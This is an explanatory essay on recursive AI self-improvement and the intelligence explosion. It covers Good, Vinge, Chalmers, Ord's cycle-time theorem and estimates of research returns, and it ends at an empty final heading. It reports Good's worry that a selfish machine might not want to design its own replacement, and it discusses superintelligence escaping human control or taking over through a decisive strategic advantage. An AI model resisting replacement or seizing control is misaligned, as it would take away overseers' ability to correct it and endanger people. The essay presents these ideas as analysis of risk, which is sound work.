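# Runaway AI self-improvement: shrinking cycle times, the limits on them, and takeover without an intelligence explosion

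## What the runaway claim says

Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more to the AI after it. The term covers cases ranging from a model that writes some of its successor's code to a hypothetical system that does all of the research without people. An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by AI's own contribution to AI research. Many people who expect one also expect it to produce superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

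Some of this is already ordinary practice. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that Claude can finish most of a given task from a brief instruction while people supervise. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported the figure in *What is recursive self-improvement?* and noted that the leading companies define the term differently. Some count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others count only a fully autonomous loop. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the broad sense in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), including cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. The broad sense has the advantage of leaving open the disputed question of whether the loop leads to anything dramatic.

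### Good's argument

The standard form of the argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

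Suppose people built the first ultraintelligent machine. It is then an example of the best that human designers can do. Because the machine is a better designer than people are, it can design something better than itself. Its successor is in turn a better designer than the machine that made it, so the same reasoning applies again.

Good had sketched the idea a few years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, working up to that of a baby and then of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it its own construction, and asking it for a larger and far more economical design. A footnote defines "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which doesn't imply that progress becomes infinite by some date. Good also thought the process could stall. Machine intelligence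 might have a ceiling, though he thought the odds were against it, and a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. His remedy for the second problem was to let the machine improve itself instead. He guessed 1978 for the whole development, but by 1965 he said only that it was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century.

Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people would ever need to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to explain how to control it. Later writers often quote the sentence without this condition.

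Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did not share Good's hope that such a machine could be kept under human control. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that it would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits. He added a claim missing from Good's passage, that the machines would create still more intelligent successors "on a still-shorter time scale". He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and thought its arrival might surprise even the researchers who caused it, because they would believe they were only adjusting some parameters.

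In 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put numbers on the shortening time scale, with each doubling of computing speed taking half as long as the one before. He later abandoned that argument and its forecast of 2021. Much of his later case took shape in disputes with the economist Robin Hanson, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) restates Good's thesis as a question about the returns an AI system gets from putting its thinking into improving its own thinking. Low returns give a "fizzle". Returns like those of the existing world economy give a "combustion", a gradual rise in growth rates. High returns on short time scales give an explosion.

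The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a case in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) for superhuman AI arriving within the first third of the twenty-first century. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the idea to a wide readership. In it, he treats the speed of the explosion as depending on how much effort goes into improving the AI and how hard the AI is to improve. He gives equal attention to what a superintelligence could do with its lead.

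### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the most careful statement of the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He broke it into three premises and made each conditional on nothing getting in the way, such as a disaster, a loss of interest or deliberate prevention.

1. Equivalence: before long there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Extension: soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
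3. Amplification: soon after that, there will be superintelligence, which Chalmers sets about as far above the best human as the best human is above a mouse.

In this argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so it can succeed without a sudden runaway.

Chalmers supports equivalence by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and that people with foresight should manage it faster. The case for extension depends on whether the method that produces human-level intelligence can be improved to produce more. Human reproduction is a method that can't, since doing it better does not yield geniuses, but designers can usually improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer.

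Amplification is Good's argument, and the runaway claim depends mostly on it. Chalmers supposes that the first smarter-than-human system exceeds its creator's intelligence by some amount. If each system can always build another that exceeds its own intelligence by that amount, successive systems eventually reach superintelligence. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

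The runaway claim depends on the thesis because a chain of machines that each build a better one may never reach superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence is 100 times human intelligence, on some suitable scale. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the chain gets there in 49 generations. Chalmers considers a way the thesis could fail, in which a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every generation still improves on its creator, but the chain never gets more than about 21% above its starting point.

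The thesis could fail because of diminishing returns, because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems are not better designers. Chalmers defends it by arguing that it only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, over enough steps to reach superintelligence. This makes the thesis much easier to satisfy, but it doesn't show that any real type of system satisfies it. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions are scientifically implausible and that Chalmers and Bostrom do not overcome the grounds for doubt.

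The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that an argument that works on one measure will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. For the same reason, the steady rise in chess ratings can't settle whether returns are diminishing. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) argues against Good that chess programs have gained rating points in a nearly straight line for over 30 years, while computing power and algorithm performance grew exponentially. But chess ratings are logarithmic, and Ord observes that the same record shows exponential growth if one measures the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

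Chalmers avoids the trouble with "intelligence" by dropping the word. The argument requires only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a link between that capacity and the things people care about. The link may hold for some of these things and not others, and it is more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

### Four claims, and a fifth

The words "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" often cover several claims at once:

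1. AI helps with AI research.
2. AI progress speeds up as a result.
3. The speed-up continues without bound, so that progress heads towards a finite date.
4. The world is soon a radically different place.

AI now clearly helps with AI research, but this does not necessarily speed up progress. If improvements become harder to find as fast as AI adds to the research effort, its help only maintains the existing pace.

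A bounded speed-up could still bring many of the same dangers. Ord gives the example of AI research that runs ten times faster, so that each year brings what would have been a decade of human-only progress. The curve keeps its shape, and progress does not become infinite at a finite date. The best-known survey result on the subject concerns a speed-up of this size. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, cites a 2023 poll of machine learning researchers in which 53% gave at least even odds to an intelligence explosion. The poll defined that as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster in under five years because AI automates most research and development. Respondents could consider this likely and still reject the idea of unbounded acceleration.

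Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field believes that a real system would reach infinity at a finite date. Those who use such models think the curve fits for a while, perhaps across a huge range of capability, until growth meets some limit.

The last claim, about the world, can be true without the others, and they can be true without it. AI could improve rapidly at tasks whose answers a computer can check but stay mediocre at much else, in which case dramatic progress inside a laboratory would change the outside world less than one might expect. Conversely, Hanson modelled an economy in which software copies of human brains do the work. Yudkowsky notes that this economy doubles in size within months, even though the model includes no agent smarter than existing people.

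A fifth claim, that a one-step superintelligence could take over, doesn't depend on the loop. Such a system would come directly out of one training run or one new method, with no chain of self-built successors. If it is possible and could gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage (a lead in technology or other means large enough to allow complete world domination), it could take over without ever improving itself. Showing that recursive self-improvement is slow would not refute this claim. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly argues that smarter-than-human AI could threaten human survival whether or not it emerges from rapid self-improvement, although an explosion would make that more likely.

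### What one cycle is

Good and Chalmers write of machines that design machines. With present-day AI, a "generation" is a longer and messier affair.

A current model is a neural network, in effect a very large collection of adjustable numbers. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the network predicts what comes next in an enormous amount of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers a little after each error. This takes a great deal of computing power. Developers then make the network more useful through post-training. They show it examples of good answers and have it attempt mathematics or programming problems, where software can check the results and reinforce whatever worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining, while recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and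 from extra computing power when the model is used. It also says that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

With that much at stake, developers first test their ideas in experiments on smaller models. Most ideas fail or make little difference. The rest go into the next large run.

The loop closes when the finished model starts working on the company's own research, writing code, running experiments and suggesting what to try next. The cycle time, which Ord calls generation time, is the time from then until the model's successor starts the same work.

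Some improvements need only part of the development cycle. A company can get a better system much sooner by repeating the post-training on an existing network, or by rewriting the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools. Improvements that need new chips or new factories take far longer. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates a software loop, a chip technology loop and a chip production loop, and puts the shortest delays in the software loop. A software intelligence explosion would come from better algorithms, data and training methods while the stock of chips stays fixed.

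Cycle time is easy to confuse with doubling time, the time a measure of capability takes to double. A three-month cycle that doubles capability and a six-month cycle that quadruples it have the same doubling time. Doubling time depends on both how long a cycle lasts and how much it improves capability, so a falling doubling time does not by itself show that cycles are getting shorter.

Growth models in this field use A for the level of AI technology, which usually means research output per unit of computing power. The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplest model, an explosion happens when r is above 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one research input, such as labour, can replace another, such as computing power. When σ is below 1, the scarce input limits research output.

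### Three kinds of growth

A quantity that starts at 1 and gains 1 every year grows linearly and reaches 11 after ten years. If it doubles every year instead, it grows exponentially and reaches 1,024 in the same time. It eventually passes any given number, but it is still finite at every date.

Now suppose a quantity starts at 1 and its first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on. It reaches 1,024 about 17 hours before the end of the second year and passes a million with roughly a minute left. Its growth is called singular because it passes every finite level before that year ends.

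Singular growth passes every level by a finite date, but growth can be faster than exponential without being singular. Suppose a measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. It will overtake every exponential, so its growth is super-exponential, but Ord shows that there is no finite date by which it passes every level. Rising growth rates alone are therefore no evidence that growth is singular.

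## How shrinking cycle times can add up to a finite date

Suppose human engineers take two years to double the speed of computers. Now suppose AI systems replace them, thinking at human speed and running on the same computers they are improving. The first doubling still takes two years. After that the AI engineers think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year. The third doubling takes six months, and the fourth takes three. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, and by then computing speed has doubled infinitely many times.

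Yudkowsky made this argument in 1996, in four lines of a mailing-list message, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (Yudkowsky, 1996), and later gave it up. It also opens his essay *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), and *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes that passage. Yudkowsky calculated his date of 2021 from the computing speeds of the day, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power. Papworth responded with a joke that, at their current growth rate, Elvis impersonators would make up a third of the world's population by 2019.

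### Solomonoff's model

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had worked out a similar model a decade earlier, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Ord retells it as the series of 2 years, 1 year and 6 months, but in the original, progress is continuous rather than in steps, and the number of AI researchers grows along with their speed of progress.

In his account, the price of computing normally halves every four years through the work of a few thousand people. Once money can buy AI researchers, the effective research community grows and the price falls proportionally faster. When AI has doubled the size of the community, the price halves every two years. As the price falls, each dollar buys more AI researchers.

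In symbols, c is the size of the research community and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on AI researchers, scaled so that one year of spending at R = 1 would buy enough AI researchers to match the whole human community at the starting price of computing.

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733·c

The number 0.1733 makes the price halve every four years while c stays at 1. Together the equations give dc/dt = 0.0866(c² − 1) + R. Because of the squared term, c passes every finite size by a fixed date for any positive level of spending. Solomonoff calculated that this takes 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, so cutting the budget by a factor of a hundred makes the wait less than five times as long.

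He also applied the model to estimated hardware costs. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 million, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would reduce that to $100 million. If spending then continued at $10 million a year, the model would reach infinity about 11 years later.

Solomonoff conceded that infinity was "a bit high" and predicted growth by a factor of at least 100 instead. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He thought the weak point in these equations was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper at an exponential rate. In his view, it had done so only because radically new technologies kept arriving.

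### What the series takes for granted

The four-year total needs at least five assumptions:

1. AI systems do all the work that a doubling requires, so no step waits for a person.
2. Research speeds up in proportion to computing speed. If the computers run twice as fast, a given piece of research takes half as long.
3. Every doubling takes the same amount of thinking (two years at the original human speed), however many doublings came before it.
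4. Experiments, factories and funding all speed up along with the thinking.
5. The doublings never run out.

Hanson attacked the third assumption in the same 1996 exchange. He pointed out that improvement might get harder so quickly that smarter beings take longer over each step than their predecessors did. If each doubling takes 50% more thinking than the last, the doublings still get shorter (24 months, 18 months, 13½ months and so on), but the total rises from four years to eight. If each takes twice as much thinking as the last, the extra speed only cancels the extra difficulty, so every doubling takes two years and there is no finite date.

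Yudkowsky replied that "all you need is recursive Moore's Law", Moore's law being the regular doubling of computing power. But Hanson was questioning whether computing power would keep doubling with every two years of thinking. Hal Finney raised a similar doubt in *Re: Hans Moravec*, a 1999 mailing-list exchange. He expected diminishing returns, and further losses from coordinating ever more computers and people.

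Yudkowsky later examined the second assumption. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagines that engineers at the chipmaker Intel can use only computers from 1998. He thought it would be "way off base" to expect their progress to fall back to roughly its 1998 rate. If he is right, computing speed isn't the main limit on chip design. This doesn't refute the series, which concerns engineers who think faster themselves, not just engineers with faster tools. But it does count against assuming that research speeds up by the same factor as the computers.

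Ord sees great obstacles in the third and fourth assumptions. Sustaining Moore's law has taken ever more labour and capital, and there is a limit to how quickly companies can bring a new generation of chips into production, especially when it requires a new manufacturing method.

### When infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time

Doubling the speed of the researchers is only one way to shorten a cycle. Whatever the cause, infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time only if the sum of their lengths converges, meaning the running total approaches some fixed number. This requires cycle times to shrink towards zero, and to do so fast enough.

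If the first cycle takes 12 months and each later cycle is 10% shorter than the one before, the cycles last 12 months, 10.8, 9.72 and so on. Their total length is the length of the first cycle divided by the fraction by which cycles shrink, or 12 ÷ 0.1 = 120 months. The first ten cycles take 78 of those months, and the 25th is the first to last less than a month. The time left is always ten times the length of the cycle about to start. The 57th cycle lasts about a day, so about ten days remain when it starts.

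If the nth cycle instead takes 12/n months, the cycles last 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on. These cycles shrink much faster at the start, but their sum has no limit. The third and fourth cycles last at least 3 months each, so together they take at least 6 months. The next four last at least 1½ months each and the next eight at least ¾ of a month each, so each of these groups also takes at least 6 months. The grouping can continue indefinitely, with each group twice as large as the last and adding at least another 6 months.

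The sum converges if n is raised to any power above 1. The table shows the total time in months for several rules, each starting with a 12-month cycle.

| Length of cycle n | First 10 cycles | First 100 | First 1,000 | All cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 12 | 120 | 1,200 | 12,000 | no limit |
| 12/n | 35.1 | 62.2 | 89.8 | no limit |
| 12/n^1.01 | 34.8 | 61.0 | 87.0 | 1,207 |
| 12/n² | 18.6 | 19.6 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
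| 10% shorter each time | 78.2 | 120.0 | 120.0 | 120 |

After a thousand cycles, the totals for 12/n and 12/n^1.01 differ by less than three months, even though the first sum grows without limit and the second never exceeds about a century. Nobody could tell from the first few dozen cycles which rule applied, particularly if the data were noisy. Ord concludes more generally that, without strong assumptions about the formula, measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out that growth is heading for a finite date.

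A convergent series is also easy to fit to a handful of points. Gerald Hawkins fitted one to "mindsteps", fundamental shifts in human thinking, with each interval a quarter as long as the one before. The dates converge on 2053. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, points out that the formula rests on only five data points.

### How much faster the machines have to get

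In the 2, 1, ½ series, the machines double in speed with every generation, so the twentieth generation is more than 500,000 times as fast as the first. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that a finite date requires far less speedup than this.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing speed, and that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. These assumptions lead to a finite date, but he thought the first was "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect. He then weakened the link between knowledge and speed to see when the finite date would disappear. If computing power grows in direct proportion to knowledge, the result is ordinary exponential growth, but if it grows as the square of knowledge, the finite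 date remains. He thought a square could easily arise, since the power of each computer and the number of computers could both grow in proportion to knowledge.

Ord translates the result into cycles. Suppose every generation requires the same amount of work, and the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first. If the first cycle takes 12 months, the nth takes 12/n months, and the total time grows without limit. If the nth generation is instead n² times as fast, infinitely many cycles take less than 20 months in total. The twentieth generation needs to be only 400 times as fast as the first.

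The borderline between speed-ups that give a finite date and those that don't lies between n and n², much closer to n. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, located it using logarithmic factors, which grow very slowly. In terms of cycles, a speed-up of n × log n is slightly too slow to give a finite date, while n × (log n)² is fast enough. Similarly, n × log n × log(log n) is too slow, while n × log n × (log(log n))² is fast enough. Adding further layers of logarithms in this way narrows the gap indefinitely.

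Moravec's borderline also applies to software. If each AI system makes its successor quicker to train, cycles get shorter without any new chips. Ord notes that the training times sum to a finite total as long as the speed-up stays above the borderline. The speed-up needed in any one generation is modest, but every generation has to achieve it. If training becomes a million times faster and then stops improving, every later cycle takes the same amount of time, and the total grows without limit.

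Some people reject a model simply because it gives an infinite result. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred a formula that doesn't reach infinity by a finite date, because a finite world could hardly yield infinite knowledge. Sandberg thinks this kind of argument is too hasty, since a model that reaches infinity only has to fit for a while.

### Ord's theorem

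So far the question has been whether infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord adds the question of what the cycles achieve. In his model, A moves to a new level at the end of each cycle and stays there until the next one ends. His theorem is that A grows singularly exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- The cycle times sum to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher known for his paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
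- A grows without limit as the cycles go on. This is the boundlessness condition.

Suppose both conditions hold and the cycle times sum to four years. Then every cycle ends before the four years are up. A passes any given level during some cycle, so it passes that level within four years, which is what singular growth means.

If the cycle times have no finite total, only finitely many cycles can end before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite on that date. If A has a ceiling, it can't pass that ceiling, however short or numerous the cycles are.

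Both conditions must be met. Chalmers's chain of machines, in which each gain is half the one before, would stay below its ceiling even if it ran through infinitely many generations in an afternoon.

Ord shows how sharp the division is with two extreme cases. In one, cycle times shrink as 1/n and each cycle multiplies A by 2 to the power A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and then a number with 620 digits. The growth isn't singular, because the cycle times have no finite total. In the other case, cycle times shrink as 1/n^1.01 and the nth cycle adds 1/n to A. A thousand cycles add only about 7.5, but this growth is singular because the cycle times have a finite total.

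A fixed cycle time rules out singular growth. Suppose every cycle takes a year and A gains its own square each time. Starting from 2, A gains 4 to reach 6, then 36 to reach 42, then 1,764 to reach 1,806. After ten years it has 417 digits, but it is still finite, as it will be in every later year. The same holds if cycle times vary but never fall below some minimum, because a loop whose cycles take at least a month can grow no faster than one whose cycles always take a month.

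The theorem is fairly simple, but it clarifies that anyone who predicts singular growth has to explain how cycle times could keep falling towards zero. They can't rely on the size of the improvements, since even tiny ones are enough if they never dry up. Ord thinks cycle times are highly unlikely to keep falling this way in real AI development, so he regards super-exponential but non-singular growth as the default for an explosive process.

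This is only limited reassurance. In Ord's extreme pair, if the first cycle lasts 12 months, the singular process takes a century to reach its singularity, and the non-singular process is overwhelmingly ahead for nearly all of that time. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to how much will happen in the next ten years.

### Why a vanishing doubling time is not enough

Doubling times are easier to measure than cycle times, but a doubling time that falls towards zero does not imply that A will become infinite at a finite date. In the yearly squaring example, the doubling time falls towards zero, yet A remains finite at every date.

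In the first year A triples from 2 to 6. That is about 1.6 doublings in 12 months, so the doubling time is 7.6 months. In the second year A grows sevenfold, and the doubling time falls to 4.3 months. It falls to 2.2 months in the third year and 1.1 in the fourth, then roughly halves every year, approaching zero.

But the number of doublings per year roughly doubles at the same time. The doublings in any one year always add up to 12 months, so the total never converges. Cycles of 12/n months behaved similarly, because each batch contained shorter cycles but more of them.

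Doubling times also depend on the choice of scale. In the same example, the doubling time of the logarithm of A settles at 12 months. Two observers could therefore disagree about whether the doubling time of the same progress was shrinking. They would still agree about the cycle time, which they can read off a calendar, and about whether growth was singular, since the logarithm of A grows without limit whenever A does.

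Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their current cycle times, especially for pretraining and for post-training on problems whose answers software can check. These reports would show how short the cycles have become and whether they have stopped shrinking, which doubling times alone can't show. Even a full record, though, would not settle whether the cycles will keep shrinking forever, and fast enough to add up to a finite date.

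### When many loops overlap

AI companies run many improvement cycles at once. They train one model while testing another, rewrite their tools every week and pass ideas between teams as they come up. With enough overlapping cycles, progress might look smooth rather than divided into rounds, and equations for smooth growth do allow growth to become infinite at a finite date without using cycle times. If so, Ord's theorem could be an artefact of dividing progress into steps.

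Ord's answer is a smooth equation with a time delay. The current rate of improvement depends on the level that A had one cycle time ago:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

If the delay T is fixed, A still can't become infinite in a finite time. With a one-year delay, the rate of improvement throughout the coming year depends on levels that A reached in the past year, all of which are finite, so A gains only a finite amount. The same reasoning applies to every later year, because A's past levels are still finite when it begins. Under the squaring rule, if A is 2 until the start, it rises smoothly to 6 after one year, about 23 after two and about 192 after three. This is slower than the stepwise version, which reaches 1,806 after three years.

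Ord also lets the delay vary. Singular growth then becomes possible, but only if the delay shrinks towards zero quickly enough as the finite date approaches. The stepwise model has the same requirement, and he considers it slightly more accurate and easier to work with.

Overlapping training runs makes new systems arrive more often. Suppose a training run takes three months, and developers can't change a model's design once its run has begun. A company that started a new run every week could release a new model every week. But each model would contain only ideas that were at least three months old at release, so each improvement would take at least three months to feed into the next.

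The objection is stronger when a loop is short. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, and if that loop could sustain progress on its own, the delay would hardly matter. Ord expects such loops to run out of gains quickly while the underlying model stays the same.

Smooth equations without a delay can still be good approximations when little changes within a single cycle. If a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, for example, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, and for most purposes one can ignore the steps. The approximation fails for the squaring rule with yearly cycles, because the smooth equation reaches infinity after six months, halfway through the first cycle.

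## How much improvement each round of research buys

Short cycles achieve little if each one improves AI by less and less. Most attempts to work out what research effort buys start from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In his model, the level of technology A rises at a rate that depends on how much research people are doing and how much they have already discovered:

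dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice, researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating, so λ is lower. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%.

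The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed group of researchers could improve A by the same percentage every year. With β = 0.5, their yearly percentage improvement falls by 29% each time A doubles.

The number of researchers therefore has to keep rising for A to grow at a steady percentage rate. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, it has to rise by 78% each time A doubles. Economists call the model "semi-endogenous" because research drives growth inside the model, while the growth in the number of researchers comes from outside it.

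AI could bring that growth inside. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C, and A measures how much research each unit of computing power produces. Research labour is then L = C × A, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Doubling A now doubles research labour. In the example, labour rises by 100% when 78% would have been enough to keep the growth rate steady, so growth speeds up. More generally, steady growth requires labour to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ) for every doubling of A, which is less than 2 whenever λ is larger than β. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β. If r is above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date. If r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially, and if r is below 1, growth gradually slows. Ord derives the same equation but uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β.

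Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, gives an example that assumes no duplicated work. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If each doubling continues to take 50% more papers than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

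### A finite date can be a long way off

In Jones's model with AI labour, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes 6 months and λ = 0.6. If β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last, so all the doublings together take 6 ÷ (1 − 0.933), or about 90 months. If β = 0.3, r is 2, each doubling takes about 81% as long, and the total is about 32 months.

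In both cases A reaches infinity in a finite time, but for r = 1.2 the acceleration would be hard to notice at first. After one year A has grown 4.2-fold, compared with 4-fold if every doubling had taken 6 months. After two years it has grown 23-fold instead of 16-fold, and after four years about 2,100-fold instead of 256-fold.

Growth can be fast even while it is slowing down. Forethought works through a case with r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last (41 days, 55, 74, 100), yet AI software still improves about 30-fold in ten months. In the singular process with r = 1.2, doublings get shorter, but the first takes 6 months, so software improves only about 3-fold in ten months and takes about three and a half years to catch up. For the first few years, the loop's starting speed can matter more than whether r is above or below 1.

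The equation also leaves out cycle time. By Ord's theorem, there is no finite date if cycles stop getting shorter, whatever the value of r.

### Growth between exponential and singular

In the standard model, any growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord shows that this comes from assuming that the rate of progress is a power of A. If A grows at some other rate f(A), each small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up those times gives the time it takes A to go from its starting level to infinity:

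t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

This total is finite if f(A) is A raised to any power above 1, and infinite if f(A) is A itself, which gives exponential growth. If f(A) is A × log A, which lies between the two, the percentage growth rate rises without limit, so A overtakes every exponential, but the total is still infinite.

At this rate, the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If log A doubles every year, A is squared every year, going from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. After ten years it has 1,025 digits but is still finite.

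Growth at the rate A^1.01 is singular, unlike growth at the rate A × log A (using natural logarithms). But A × log A is the larger rate from A = 3 up to about 10^281, and if both processes start at 3, the non-singular one reaches 10^281 about 15 times sooner. No measure of AI is likely to get near that level, so the singular process would be slower for all practical purposes.

Ord suggests one way A × log A could arise. If A is the number of AI researchers, and they learn from each other's work, each one might contribute slightly more as their number grows, in proportion to log A. He concedes that the zone is narrow. Even a little duplicated work, or slightly harder ideas, could push growth out of it. He thinks the zone matters only once the model accounts for the time each cycle takes.

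### Estimates of r

People can estimate r before AI does all the research. When effort and technology both grow at steady exponential rates, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applied this first to the US economy, using data from Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues. Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity grew by an average of 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15% a year, which makes r about 0.27. A statistical model that allows for random fluctuations gave 0.25, and Bloom's team had reported 0.32. With r at 0.25, steady growth would require 16 times as much research labour for every doubling of productivity.

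Returns in software look much higher. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers test each proposed change, so Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests. They measured A by how much less computing power Stockfish needed to play equally well. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above 1.

They had far less data for four other areas: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming, and solvers for logic puzzles known as SAT problems. For each, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years, which they compared with the number of people publishing on the subject. They started with a wide range for r and updated it on that single data point. All four medians were above 1, but none significantly. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D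 Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary from the research group where they worked, puts more weight on the chess estimate than on the other four.

Eth and Davidson started from these results and added a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, which makes r about 4. They then raised their estimates. Counting the gains from better ways of using a trained model, on top of those from better training, might double r, and counting new abilities that don't show up as efficiency might double it again. Their best guess was 1 to 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power for their experiments. These adjustments are judgements, and they are as large as the differences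 between the estimates.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made a new estimate for language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central value is 1.89, and the whole range is above 1. When they instead measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power, the result was about 0.96.

The newest estimate of r is close to the threshold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) mainly measured how quickly the computing power needed to run a model falls for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. Pooling this with three estimates based on training, he put efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, which makes r 1.07. He added a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining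 human research tasks quickly enough.

The table lists the software estimates. Its last column gives the factor by which research labour must rise for each doubling of A to keep growth steady. If that factor is below 2, AI labour on fixed chips would rise by more than the required amount. Forethought's ranges are judgements, and the others are 90% or 95% intervals.

| Source | What improved | Central r | Range | Labour needed per doubling |
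|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | chess engine | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 2.3 |
| Erdil and colleagues | linear programming | 1.1 | – | 1.9 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 1.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | reinforcement learning | 1.6 | – | 1.5 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | 3.5 | – | 1.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 1.7 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.4 |
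| Forethought | AI software, growing stock of chips | – | 1–4 | 1.2–2 |
| Forethought | AI software, fixed stock of chips | – | 0.5–2 | 1.4–4 |
| Tadepalli | efficiency of AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 1.9 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but this is weaker support than it looks, because several of them share data and methods and the estimate with the best data is below 1. Tadepalli varied his inputs across the published evidence and got a value above 1 in 56% of cases. His sources differ by a factor of about ten on the rate of efficiency progress, and this input accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens in his model, more than all his other inputs combined.

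### What the estimates leave out

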